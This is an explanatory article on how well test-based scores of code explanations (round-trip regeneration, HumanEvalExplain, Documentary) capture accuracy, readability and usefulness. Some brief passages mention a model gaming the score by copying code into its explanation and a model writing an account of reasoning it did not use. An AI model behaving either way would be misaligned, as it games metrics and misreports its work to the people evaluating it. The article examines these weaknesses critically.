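# What test-based scores of code explanations measure, and what they miss about readability and usefulness to developers

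## What is a test-based explanation score, and what is construct validity?

A code explanation is prose that describes a program or part of one. It can be a one-sentence summary of a function, a docstring (a description placed at the start of the function's source code), a line-by-line commentary for students, or a note on why a program fails and how to fix it. Programmers read explanations so that they don't have to work everything out from the code. In *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) note that programmers want good documentation but are notorious for writing it poorly, partly because they lack time. Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* that developers increasingly rely on language models instead, which often produce summaries that sound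 confident but miss what the code actually does. These explanations therefore need checking, but there are far too many to check by hand.

A test-based explanation score automates the check with unit tests, which are small programs that call a function with a chosen input and compare the output with the right answer. Researchers give the explanation to a language model, called the reader model, which uses it to write or repair code. They then run the tests on that code and score the explanation by the results. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 handwritten Python problems, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem (Szalontai, Szalay and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models for Code Summarization*). *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes a benchmark built this way, and *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin,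 2024) uses the same process of turning code into prose and back to evaluate the models themselves.

The older automatic method, BLEU, compares wording. It comes from machine translation and counts how many words and short word sequences in a generated text also occur in a reference text, usually one written by a person. For example, a Python function might return the second-largest distinct value in a list, so that [9, 9, 5] gives 5, and the reference might read "Returns the second largest distinct value of the list." An explanation that drops only the word "distinct" is wrong about [9, 9, 5], but all eight of its words occur in the reference, so its single-word score is 8/8. "Drops duplicates, then gives the number just below the maximum" is correct but scores 2/10, because the only words it shares with the reference are two uses of "the". The full metric also counts sequences of up to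 four words and penalises short texts, but calculating it does not involve running the function.

Haque and colleagues make the same criticism of word overlap. Replacing "delete" with "add" makes a summary wrong, while "remove" would be fine, but word overlap scores both replacements the same. When they compared metrics with how similar programmers found the summaries, BLEU ranked near the bottom. Metrics that compare meaning did better, but they also need a reference text.

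Human raters can judge an explanation directly against the code, but they are slow. The same study paid thirty professional Java programmers $60 an hour, and each needed around three and a half hours for 210 functions, for a total of roughly $6,300. An automatic metric can cover tens of thousands of examples. In *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (2022), four researchers assessed just 20 explanations together and had to decide what made a single line correct. They marked "less than or equal to x" as wrong where the code checked "less than x". A test can catch that error instantly if one of the inputs is x.

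### Four qualities and a fifth

Psychologists use the word "construct" for the quality that a score is supposed to measure. The phrase "a good explanation" can refer to at least four constructs, and an explanation can easily be good in one of these senses but not in another.

Behavioural alignment is agreement between what an explanation says a program does and what the program does when it runs. Khatib and colleagues show how it fails. They changed a method that returned the first element of a heap (a data structure that keeps its smallest element first) so that it returned the last. GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest element, which is what such a method normally does. Across 150 altered versions of 50 human-written programs, people comparing GPT-4's summaries from before and after the change could identify the change 49.3% of the time, compared with 85.3% for summaries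 by the newer GPT-5.2.

Readability is how easily the intended reader can take in the text. GPT-4's sentence about the heap is short and readable but false, while other explanations are accurate but hard to get through. Dristi and Dwyer (2026) present *SONAR*, which scores code summaries mostly by regenerating code from them, but they acknowledge that regeneration gives no useful signal about a purely textual property. They instead measure fluency, which is one part of readability, by how probable the wording is under a language model.

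Comprehension is what a reader understands after reading, whereas readability is a property of the text in relation to that reader. Someone can read a paragraph easily and still misunderstand it, or struggle through it and understand it correctly. To measure comprehension, a researcher has to set a task that depends on it, such as predicting the function's output on a new input. Haque and colleagues asked their programmers whether a summary lacked information in a way that could hinder understanding. The programmers' answers are useful, informed opinions about comprehension, but they don't measure it.

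Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a developer's performance on a stated task. The task has to be stated because an explanation can help with one task and not with another. Dristi and Dwyer found this dependence when language models were the readers. Their correctness score correlated at 0.59 with a model's success at writing an efficient, working version of the function from the summary. Correctness had no significant correlation with success at finding the matching Java function in a collection, while abstraction, meaning freedom from implementation detail, had a weak one (0.18). For writing tests, abstraction was associated with worse results (−0.21). Developers do more varied things with an explanation, so its usefulness to them probably depends on the task at least as much, though these results don't show that.

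A fifth quality is faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reports the reasoning a model actually used to reach its output. Suppose a model repairs a function by reproducing a memorized patch, then writes an account of how it deduced the fault. The account may describe the fault and the repair correctly, and a second model may use it to produce code that passes every test, but neither result shows whether the first model deduced the fault.

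Explanations of repairs are partly meant to convey the model's rationale, so it is easy to confuse whether an explanation is correct with whether it reflects how the model found the repair. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) presents a check that alters the faulty program, sometimes preserving its behaviour and sometimes changing it, and asks the model how to fix each altered version. The same model then judges whether those fixes apply to the original program. An explanation for an equivalent program should apply, so if the model judges that it does not, the model has contradicted itself and its explanation is probably incorrect. This check provides evidence about correctness only, because a model could pass with consistent explanations unrelated to how it found the repair.

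### What construct validity means

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses how to interpret test scores for attributes such as anxiety, for which no single outside measure is fully adequate. It gives the example of a test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if people use X only to predict sweating, but not if they claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. If it does, a threat to students' finances should give a different result from a threat to their grades, and the investigator has to test whether it does.

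An explanation score involves the same step from observation to interpretation. The observation is that a particular reader model, given the text, wrote a function that passed eight of ten tests. One interpretation is that the text is mostly accurate. Another, which goes much further beyond the observation, is that developers will find the text clear. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A score can therefore have good support under one interpretation and none under another, so a claim that a metric is valid is incomplete unless it states what the metric is a valid measure of.

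They argue that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations, which they call a nomological network. For explanations, this network can start very small. If a score measures behavioural alignment, it should fall when an editor changes the described behaviour by deleting a word, but not when the editor only makes the grammar clumsy. If it measures readability, clumsy grammar should lower it. Because these predictions differ, evidence can distinguish between the two interpretations.

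Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, broadened the idea of validity to apply to the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, because a score depends on who responds and in what setting as well as on the test items. Gren (2018), in *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards in Behavioral Software Engineering*, applied this view to software research and complained that researchers often treat validity as a quick fix, a short list of threats at the end of a paper. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the concept to language model benchmarks. One question it addresses is whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of what they are meant to measure.

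Messick names two threats to construct validity and says that both operate in every assessment. Construct under-representation means that the assessment leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. This can lower a score, as when a history exam uses such difficult prose that weak readers fail questions whose answers they know. It can also raise a score, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test.

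What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick admits that this is contentious. For example, a reader model can often extract the facts from a badly written explanation. That is useful for measuring behavioural alignment, but it makes the score a poor measure of readability, because bad writing may not lower it.

Cronbach and Meehl also give an example that applies fairly well to reader models. Researchers had measured "empathy" by how well a judge predicted a stranger's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis then showed that the scores depended on general habits that affected how the judge saw everybody, so they could not count as evidence of skill in understanding a particular person. An explanation score likewise depends on both the text and its reader, so a high score may be due in large part to the reader.

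Not everyone accepts this definition of validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts the view of Messick and of Kane, another validity theorist, with Borsboom's causal approach. Messick and Kane ask whether evidence supports an interpretation and set aside whether the construct is real. The paper objects that this makes construct validity extremely broad and gives researchers little help in working out what a construct such as "reasoning" is. It also mentions a proposal to treat the rival accounts as complementary. The dispute seems less pressing for behavioural alignment, where researchers can observe inputs and outputs, than for comprehension, where a theory of the mental models readers form would help a good deal.

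### One function, four explanations

The function that returns the second-largest distinct value is small enough to show all of this at once. In Python it could look like this:

```
def pick(scores):
    unique = set(scores)
    ordered = sorted(unique)
    return ordered[-2]
```

The set removes duplicates, and position −2 is the second-to-last element. The function has ten tests, two of which have a tied maximum, as in [9, 9, 5]. A reader model that writes competent code and takes each text literally receives four explanations.

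| | Explanation | All ten tests | Without the two tie tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Returns the second-largest distinct value in the list." | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 |
| B | "Returns the second-largest value in the list." | 8 of 10 | 8 of 8 |
| C | "Puts the scores into a set named unique, sorts unique into ordered, and returns the item of ordered at position −2." | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 |
| D | A, followed by: "Equal scores count once, because joint winners share first place and the caller wants the next score down." | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 |

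Given B, the reader model writes code that sorts the list without removing duplicates and returns the second-to-last item. For [9, 9, 5] the code returns 9, but the test expects 5. Duplicates below the maximum don't affect the result, so [9, 5, 5] still gives 5. B therefore fails only the two tests with a tied maximum, and the score has detected a real fault, a missing word that changes what the function seems to do. How large the fault looks depends on the scoring rule. Dristi and Dwyer use the share of inputs on which the old and new code agree, which would give B a score of 0.8 on these ten inputs. Muennighoff and colleagues require a program to pass every test, so this attempt would count as a failure.

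Without the two tie tests, B would score the same as A, even though B is no better. The remaining tests would under-represent even behavioural alignment, the construct that best suits this kind of score. Real test sets have had such gaps. Szalontai and colleagues describe an extension of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests, which showed that the original tests had often overstated the models' performance. The ten tests here also have a gap. The function crashes on [4, 4] because the list has only one distinct value, but no test covers that input. None of the four explanations mentions the crash, yet three have perfect scores.

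A, C and D tie at 10, and more tests of the same kind would not separate them. C is a transcript of the code, so a reader model can turn it back into code almost word for word. But a developer who reads C still has to work out that the three steps find the "second-largest distinct value", which the explanation should have told them. Dristi and Dwyer noticed that Gemini's summaries also often listed the implementation step by step, which was good for correctness but bad for abstraction and fluency.

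D gives the reason for the rule about ties, and that reason is not in the code. A developer who wants to simplify the function may wonder whether the line with the set is needed. D answers that question, while A leaves room for doubt. Only watching developers could show whether D is useful, for example whether it would save this developer time or prevent a mistake. The tests also don't check whether the reason is true. If the caller did not support joint winners and D's second sentence were invented, D would still pass 10 of 10, because the rule about ties would still be right.

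The scores also depend on the reader model, even when the summaries stay the same. Khatib and colleagues decided against regeneration for this reason. Some of their alterations changed only one comparison, and noise from rewriting the code could hide whether a summary reflected the change. A and B differ by a single word, and a weaker reader that mishandles duplicates would lower A's score to 8. The reader can also raise a score if it has information besides the summary. Dristi and Dwyer, for example, give it the original function's name. The name "pick" doesn't reveal what the function does, but if the programmer had chosen "second_distinct", a sensible reader could fill in the word that B leaves out, and B would score 10.

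## How does regenerating code from an explanation produce a score?

The scores for the four explanations of `pick` were based on a hypothetical reader model that takes each text literally and always writes competent code. Real language models choose each word partly at random, so the same explanation can lead to a correct program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. Researchers therefore repeat parts of the procedure and average the results.

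### The procedure, step by step

Researchers start by selecting code whose tests depend on it. Allamanis and colleagues took passages from open-source Python projects, deleted each one in turn and reran the project's tests. The results didn't change for about 40% of the passages. The researchers dropped these because even a blank in place of the code would have passed.

A language model, here called the writer model, receives the code and writes an explanation. The researchers then hide the code, usually by deleting the body of a function and leaving its signature, the first line with the function's name and parameters. The reader model receives the explanation, any remaining code and any other context the researchers allow, and writes the missing part. The researchers insert the new code in place of the old code and run the tests. Finally, they average the results over programs, explanations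 and functions.

Allamanis and colleagues express this as a formula. The writer model *M* turns the original code *x* into an explanation *y*. The reader model, written *M*⁻¹ because it reverses the writer's step, turns *y* into a new program *x̂*. The function sim(*x̂*, *x*) measures whether the two programs behave alike. With tests, it is 1 if *x̂* passes all of them and 0 otherwise.

$$\mathrm{RTC}(x) = E_{y \sim M(x)}\Big[\,E_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(y)}\big[\mathrm{sim}(\hat{x}, x)\big]\Big]$$

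RTC stands for round-trip correctness, and *E* is an expected value, meaning an average weighted by probability. The inner average is the chance that the reader model, given one particular explanation, writes a program that passes. The outer average takes that chance over all the explanations the writer model might have produced. Nobody can calculate either exactly, so researchers draw a small number of explanations, *N_f*, and a small number of programs for each, *N_b*:

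$$\mathrm{RTC}(x) \approx \frac{1}{N_f N_b}\sum_{y}\sum_{\hat{x}} \mathrm{sim}(\hat{x}, x)$$

Suppose a writer model produces three explanations of `pick`, and the reader model writes two programs from each. Both programs written from "Returns the second-largest distinct value" pass. Both written from "Returns the second-largest value" fail the tests with a tied maximum, so each counts as 0 despite passing eight of the ten tests. "Returns the runner-up's score" doesn't say how to handle ties, and only one of its two programs removes duplicates and passes. The explanations' pass rates are 1, 0 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.5. That average doesn't show that the second explanation is wrong while the third is only vague.

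Many papers report the result as pass@1, the chance that a single generated program passes every test. It is a special case of pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* programs passes every test. If a reader model writes 20 programs and 7 pass, the estimated pass@1 is 7/20, or 35%. If a program must pass every test to count, the round-trip score is pass@1 averaged over the sampled explanations.

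### HumanEvalExplain and round-trip correctness

The procedure comes largely from two benchmarks built to compare language models. Muennighoff and colleagues had trained models to follow instructions about code and needed to test how well they wrote, repaired and explained it. To test explanation, they built HumanEvalExplain, which uses the HumanEval problems in six languages (Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C++ and Rust), with handwritten solutions and tests. A model explains a correct function shown without its docstring, and then the same model has to rebuild the function from that explanation. The researchers presented pass@k as a way to avoid the major limitations of BLEU and ROUGE, which both measure word overlap.

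GPT-4 did best, with a pass@1 of 64.6% in Python and an average of 52.1% across the six languages. When it wrote Python from the original docstrings instead, it reached 86.6%. Poor explanations may not account for the whole difference because, as Allamanis and colleagues note about their own HumanEval scores, the original docstrings contain example inputs and outputs, which a model asked for a description isn't told to supply.

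A model could cheat by putting the code itself in the explanation, so Muennighoff and colleagues removed any stretch of at least 20 characters that an explanation shared with the solution. They also limited each explanation to the length of the original docstring and stated the limit in the prompt. For `pick`, the filter would remove a copy of `ordered = sorted(unique)`, which has 24 characters, but could leave `return ordered[-2]`, which has 18. More importantly, the filter doesn't stop a model from narrating the code in ordinary prose, as explanation C did with the same three lines.

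Models couldn't count the characters they were producing, so some wrote explanations too short to specify the function, while others ran on until the length limit cut them off. Some of the differences between models therefore reflect how well they control length, which is construct-irrelevant variance if the score is meant to measure explanation. StarCoder, an open model for code, scored 0.0%, although it scored 33.6% in Python when writing code from docstrings. The researchers read each model's first ten Python outputs and disqualified any model that had produced no explanations. StarCoder had answered with more code, so its zero came from this human check, and the tests alone might have given a different score.

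Round-trip correctness had the broader aim of evaluating models on ordinary software without paying people to write problem descriptions. Allamanis and colleagues used HumanEval, the ARCADE data-science notebook tasks, and 5,961 passages from 58 open-source Python projects. They give a model a passage highlighted in its context, and the model writes a concise description of it. They then replace the passage with a "TODO" comment containing the description, and the same model implements the comment. Each prompt includes three worked examples, which are the same for all models. For the project passages, the prompt also includes up to 1,024 characters of the neighbouring code.

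They generated three descriptions of each passage and one program from each description. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. They set it to 0.8 for descriptions, so that these would differ, and to 0.1 for programs, so that the model would write its most probable code.

They capped each description at 128 characters so that long ones wouldn't have an advantage. The cap is a weak barrier against copying, because their passages ranged from 32 to 384 characters and some would fit under it whole. The three lines of `pick` would fit, at 64 characters without indentation, and so would Explanation C, at 115. They acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by reciting its input and copying it back. They consider this unlikely for models trained in the usual ways, but warn that it could arise naturally if someone trained a model to maximise the score.

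In one of their examples, a function in the more-itertools library goes through a list and yields only items that it hasn't seen recently. The hidden lines reduce the count for the oldest item once the window of recent items is full. Gemini Pro's first description explained the counting but omitted the condition that the window must be full. The second included the condition, and the third was wrong. Only the program generated from the second description passed, so the score was 1/3. Even that description was imprecise, because it used the word "discard" for an item that the original code only looked up. The generated program did discard the item, which happened to be harmless there.

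To validate the score, Allamanis and colleagues compared it with ordinary pass@1 for seven models. The correlation was 0.96 on both HumanEval and ARCADE, and they concluded that the score reflects how well models perform in the real world. This is decent support for using the score to rank coding models, though seven is a small number. It gives little support to claims about explanations. Ordinary pass@1 involves no model-written explanation, so the high correlation could easily arise because both numbers depend mainly on skill at writing code. Allamanis and colleagues are more cautious on this point, offering lift, which subtracts the pass rate with an uninformative comment, as a "weak measure" of a model's ability to describe code.

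Scores also depend heavily on the code being explained. Across the 58 projects, scores were high for a collection of textbook algorithms and lowest for jedi, a library that analyses Python programs. A score of 40% on one project and 20% on another may mean only that the second project's code is harder to describe or write.

### Documentary: revising a docstring until the code comes back

*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) uses the measurement as a goal for writing documentation. It defines documentation as equivalent to code, for a given language model and context, if the model can generate the code from the documentation and the context. Its system, Documentary, rewrites a function's docstring until the docstring meets this condition or the system stops without succeeding.

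The method starts from the existing docstring, or from an empty one if the programmer wrote none. The model sees the whole source file apart from the function's body and writes a new body. The same model then compares the new body with the original, describes the differences, gives an input on which the two would behave differently if it can find one, and ends with a verdict of "EQUIVALENT" or "DIFFERENT". If the verdict is "DIFFERENT", the model receives both versions and the list of differences, works out which part of the docstring led to each one, and corrects that part or adds what was missing. The docstring may have at most as many lines as the function. After five unsuccessful rounds, the model deletes any statement in the docstring that corresponds to nothing in the code, and the system makes one last attempt.

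The function `soft_br`, from a library that converts web pages to plain text, shows what this does to a docstring. The programmer's version is just "Soft breaks". The model used that and the rest of the file to write code that printed a new line, with a quotation mark for block quotes. The original instead calls a function named `pbr` and sets a variable named `br_toggle` to two spaces. The judge found the differences, and the revised docstring mentions a paragraph boundary, a two-space continuation and `br_toggle`. The next generated body matched the original. The revision contains real details that the programmer had left out, but the model added them because the earlier generated code had got them wrong, and a person new to the file may need different information.

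Eghbali and colleagues used a judge inside the loop because many functions lack suitable tests and running arbitrary code isn't always possible. But they used tests for the evaluation, which covered 238 functions from 12 Python projects. Only 47% of the functions had docstrings. They used the small OpenAI model gpt-4.1-nano throughout. For each function, they generated one new body from the final docstring and checked whether it gave the same test results as the original. Where Documentary had stopped without success, they used its last draft.

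With revision, 127 of 238 docstrings (53.4%) were equivalent by this measure, compared with 81 (34.0%) when the same model wrote each docstring in a single step.

The judge's verdicts were less reliable than a stopping rule should be. When Documentary claimed that a docstring was equivalent, the tests agreed in only 66.4% of cases. The same model wrote the docstring, wrote the code and judged the code, so a misunderstanding could go unnoticed at all three steps. The judge was also instructed to ignore implicit errors and exceptions, since the model doesn't know which inputs are valid. That instruction would cover the crash of `pick` on [4, 4]. A later comparison in the same paper puts Documentary's precision at 88.9% without explaining the difference, so the 66.4% reported with the main result is safer to quote.

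Success fell as functions became longer. Documentary beat the single-step method at every length except one, where the single-step method succeeded on only one function. Eghbali and colleagues attribute the decline to complexity, and longer functions are harder to describe, but the scoring rule would produce some decline even if the explanations were equally good line for line. Suppose that each detail of a function has a 95% chance of being reproduced correctly in the regenerated code, independently of the others. All the details would then be correct about 77% of the time for a function with five details, and about 36% of the time for one with twenty. The median function in this evaluation had nine lines, so the 53.4% score can't be used to predict results for much longer functions.

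Eghbali and colleagues tried limiting the docstring to half, one, two and three times the function's length, and got the best results when the limit equaled the function's length. They suspect that longer docstrings contain unnecessary information that makes the model worse at regenerating the code.

### Information sufficiency: adding documentation for the module and the repository

A function often depends on conventions that its own documentation doesn't mention. *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents MemDocAgent, a system that documents a whole repository (all the files of a software project). It describes each component (a function, method or class), then each module (a directory of code), and finally the repository. The paper evaluates the results partly with model judges and partly with a regeneration test called information sufficiency.

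The test covers 312 functions in 20 Python repositories, with 564 test cases that people curated. The researchers remove a function's body but keep its signature, give a reader model the documentation, put the regenerated function back into the repository and run the tests. They repeat this with the component's documentation alone, then with the module's documentation added, and then with the repository's as well. Two models, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5-mini, wrote the documentation in separate runs. Two others, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, did the reading. These are the pass@1 rates, averaged over the two readers:

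| What the reader model received with the signature | Written by Qwen3-Coder | Written by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Component documentation | 0.404 | 0.419 |
| Component and module | 0.461 | 0.441 |
| Component, module and repository | 0.461 | 0.469 |

With the signature alone the rate was 0.131, and with the programmers' own docstrings it was 0.175. Most of the gain therefore came from the component's documentation, and the module's added a little more. The pass@1 rates with GPT-5-mini's documentation support Bae and colleagues' claim that performance rises with every level and that the full set is best in every setting. With Qwen3-Coder's documentation, however, adding the repository document left the average unchanged, and with GPT-4o-mini as the reader the rate fell from 0.354 to 0.349. That drop is fewer than two functions in 312, so the repository document seems to have made no clear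 difference there.

Bae and colleagues attribute the low score for human docstrings to programmers writing them as short summaries. MemDocAgent's instructions require much more: arguments, return values, exceptions, side effects, and a flowchart of the main branches and loops. They forbid source code in the documentation, but a text flowchart can convey much of a function's structure without quoting any code. The comparison therefore shows that long, detailed documentation helps a model rebuild a function more than a brief summary does, not that the programmers wrote bad summaries.

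### Which design choices change the meaning of the score?

All four procedures turn prose back into code, but their differences are easy to overlook when a paper reports a single percentage.

| | HumanEvalExplain | Round-trip correctness | Documentary | Information sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader model | Same as writer | Same as writer | Same as writer; two others in a separate comparison | Two models, neither of them a writer |
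| Other context | None | Neighbouring code | Signature and rest of the file | Signature; higher-level documentation in two settings |
| A program succeeds if | It passes every test | It passes every test | Its test results match the original's | It passes the unit tests |
| Sampling | 20 per problem; 1 for GPT-4 | 3 explanations, 1 program each | 1 docstring, 1 program | Pass@1 and pass@3 |
| Limit on the explanation | Length of the docstring; no shared text of 20 characters or more | 128 characters | As many lines as the function | No source code |

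The score depends heavily on which model reads the explanation. Allamanis and colleagues deliberately use the same model to write the explanation and to regenerate the code, because a model that programs well could score badly if it had to work from another model's poor description. This makes sense for ranking models, and it lets the score reward those that can both describe and write code. Using the same model is a weakness when the aim is to judge a text. The model may succeed with its own explanation because it tends to make the same assumptions when reading as when writing, and another reader may not share them.

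The repository test shows most clearly how much the score depends on the reader. Given only the component documentation that Qwen3-Coder wrote, GPT-4o-mini had a pass rate of 0.273 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.535, almost twice as high. The ranking of the writers also changed with the reader. GPT-5-mini's documentation did better than Qwen3-Coder's with GPT-4o-mini as the reader (0.390 against 0.273) but worse with Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.448 against 0.535). Bae and colleagues report the average of the two readers, which puts GPT-5-mini's documentation slightly ahead. That average is a reasonable summary, but a study with only one reader would have shown a clear lead for one writer or the other, depending on the reader.

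Eghbali and colleagues also tested whether other models could regenerate the code from docstrings that Documentary had declared equivalent. With these docstrings, gpt-5-nano produced matching code in 89.6% of cases and gemini-2.5-flash-lite in 74.7%, so the docstrings carry over to models other than the one they were revised for. It is unclear whether these models did better or worse than the original model, because the two precision figures for the original conflict.

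What a score measures depends on what the model is given besides the explanation. If it is given only the explanation, a pass means that the text was enough for that model. If it is also given the rest of the file, a pass means that the text supplied whatever the model couldn't work out from the file. Eghbali and colleagues' claim that equivalence ensures that documentation is complete and "fully describes the code" is too strong, as their own algorithm shows. For a function without a docstring, Documentary's first round begins with an empty one. If the model can generate the body from the rest of the file and the judge accepts it, Documentary stops and returns the empty docstring as equivalent, even though it describes nothing. This result is correct under their definition of equivalence, which is relative to the context.

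Full context is closer to real work, since developers normally read documentation with the file open. It is better suited to testing whether a docstring adds enough to the surrounding code than to measuring how complete the docstring is. Similarly, when the repository test includes the module's documentation, the score applies to the whole set of documents rather than to the component's text alone.

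The same score can mean different things under different scoring rules. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a pass rate of 0.8 means that four out of five programs passed every test. Under a fractional rule, such as Dristi and Dwyer's share of matching inputs, 0.8 can mean that every program was wrong in the same way on a fifth of the inputs, as with explanation B. The fractional rule measures how much behaviour differs on the chosen inputs. The all-or-nothing rule better shows how often a reader gets everything right, but it gives no credit for an explanation with one small mistake.

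Without tests, the score can depend heavily on how the new code is compared with the original. Allamanis and colleagues also tried their method on descriptions of 1,000 code edits, for which they had no unit tests. Gemini Pro scored 12.9% when the new code had to match the original exactly, but 73.7% when similarity was measured with BLEU. The BLEU score was higher mainly because an edit leaves most of the code unchanged, so even a model that made no changes would score well. They preferred exact match, though it rejects correct code that differs in a variable name.

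Using the score as a target also changes what it means. HumanEvalExplain scores an explanation after the model has written it, but Documentary keeps revising until regeneration seems to work, so its final docstrings have been selected for their effect on one model. The 53.4% is still a fair estimate of how often the system succeeds, because separate tests determined success. It is weaker evidence that the docstrings are good in other respects, since revision can help the code generator without improving anything else.

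The number of samples usually affects only how precise an estimate is. Pass@3 is an exception because it gives credit if any of three programs works, so an explanation that often misleads can still get credit. Temperature also affects the score, because a reader at 0.1 mostly writes its preferred interpretation while a reader at 0.8 tries others. A benchmark average can be stable with very few samples. Allamanis and colleagues ran their HumanEval experiment ten times, and the scores had a standard deviation of only 1.11 percentage points, even with one program per description. Muennighoff and colleagues found that when GPT-4 wrote Python from docstrings, one sample per problem gave almost the same result as twenty (75.2% and 75.0%).

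That stability comes from averaging over many functions. If only one program is generated from an explanation, the explanation scores either 0 or 1, and if its true pass rate is one half, both scores are equally likely. Even with twenty programs, the estimated pass rate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A sample large enough to rank two models may therefore be far too small to show which of two explanations of the same function is better.

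## Does a passing score show that the explanation was accurate?

A pass shows that the reader model's program gave the right result on every test. To conclude that the explanation was accurate, a researcher also has to assume that the tests would have exposed a program built on a false description, and that the reader model worked only from the explanation. Blaming the explanation for a failure requires assuming that the reader model could have written the program from a good explanation. Any of these assumptions can be false, even when the score is only supposed to measure behavioural alignment.

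### Tests that miss the error

Suppose a writer model produces Explanation A ("Returns the second-largest distinct value in the list") and adds "Returns None if there is no second value." The added sentence is false, because `pick` crashes on a list like [4, 4]. A reader model that follows it will write a line that returns None, so the new program will be wrong in the same way. The program will still pass all ten tests, because none of them covers such a list, and the explanation will get a perfect score.

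Research on program repair has measured how often plausible errors get past tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects. A coding agent writes a patch for each issue, and tests check whether the patch works. Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed, all from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, and 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed.

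One issue concerned how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the correct patch converts it first. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed that test, then failed a new one that used a password that wasn't text.

The researchers strengthened the tests in two stages. They first identified the lines of code connected to the correct patch and had a language model write tests for those the tests didn't run. But a test can run a faulty line without checking anything that the fault changes, so in the second stage a model wrote mutants (wrong patches designed to pass the existing tests) and then wrote new tests to reject them. Three models voted on whether each mutant behaved differently from the correct patch. The process strengthened the tests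 for 50.2% of the issues.

The 19.8% figure applies to patches and isn't an error rate for explanation scores. It also depends partly on language models' judgements about which patches were wrong. But the cause of the problem applies to explanation scores too. Developers wrote the original tests to check one particular solution, and the tests were poor at rejecting others that were nearly right. Explanation scores often rely on tests that developers wrote for their own code, without considering the misunderstandings a bad description might cause. Choosing harder programs doesn't solve this. Yu and colleagues strengthened a comparable share of the tests on SWE-bench Pro, where agents solve far fewer issues.

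### Lift: what did the explanation add?

A reader model may also produce a correct program without needing the explanation. It can infer the program from the function's name, its parameters or the surrounding code, or it may have memorized the code during training. For example, HumanEval includes a function with the signature `is_palindrome(string: str) -> bool`, and a competent model needs little or no explanation to write the body.

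Allamanis and colleagues control for this with lift, the pass rate with the explanation minus the pass rate without it. For the second rate, they replace the explanation with an uninformative comment, "TODO: Implement.", which the formula calls ε:

$$L_M(x) = \mathrm{RTC}(x) - E_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(\epsilon)}\big[\mathrm{sim}(\hat{x}, x)\big]$$

Suppose the file containing `pick` prints "Second place:" before the function's result. A reader model given only this file writes ten programs, and six handle ties correctly and pass. When the model also receives Explanation A, nine of ten pass, so lift is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

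Now the programmer renames the function `second_distinct`. With that name and no explanation, nine of ten programs pass. With Explanation A it is still nine of ten, so lift is zero. The explanation is word for word the same and exactly as accurate as before. What has changed is how much it could add, which was at most 0.4 under the old name and is at most 0.1 under the new one. (Ten programs per condition is also very few. The lift of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.18, so it could easily be chance.)

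Allamanis and colleagues point out that zero lift may therefore mean that the explanation is uninformative or that the code is too easy for any explanation to help. They suggest that negative lift may mean the explanation confused the reader.

Positive lift doesn't prove that an explanation is accurate either. Suppose a reader sees only the line `pick(scores)`, without the surrounding file, and none of the ten programs it writes passes the tests. It then receives Explanation B, "Returns the second-largest value in the list", and writes ten more. All ten pass, because the tests include no ties for first place. Lift is 1.0, the highest possible value, even though the explanation is wrong for lists with such a tie, like [9, 9, 5].

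Lift is still worth calculating, because models with similar raw scores can differ widely in how much their descriptions contributed. On HumanEval, two Google models, Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S*, had almost the same round-trip score (18.9% and 18.3%), but their lifts were 3.7 and 9.8 percentage points. By subtraction, Gemini Nano 2 would have scored 15.2% without a description, and PaLM 2-S* 8.5%. Gemini Pro's average lift was 19.6 points on HumanEval and 21.5 on passages from open-source projects, and Allamanis and colleagues suggest that HumanEval's informative signatures may account for the lower figure. On their code edits, where the uninformative description was just "Edit," Gemini Pro's lift was 12.4 points out of a score of 12.9%, so almost every success depended on the description.

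### Why did docstrings barely help with whole classes?

Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, ran what amounts to a lift experiment on documentation written by programmers. They removed the method bodies from 400 Python classes in open-source projects and asked seven language models to write new ones. Each model did this with all the docstrings, with a random selection of them and with none. They then calculated the share of tests that each class passed.

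Full docstrings improved the results by 0.44% to 3.13% compared with none, depending on the model and on whether the class came from a project older than the model's training data. None of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Removing every docstring did not change the pass rate in 2,267 of 2,615 comparisons (87%). Rahman and colleagues conclude that docstrings have minimal effect for most models.

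That is a fair summary of their experiment, but it doesn't show that the docstrings were uninformative or inaccurate, because the models saw the names and signatures of the classes and methods in every condition. For example, the docstring for the method `get_domain_for_request` in the class `SubdomainMiddleware` explains that it returns the domain used to identify the subdomain for the request. A reader could have worked out most of that from the names.

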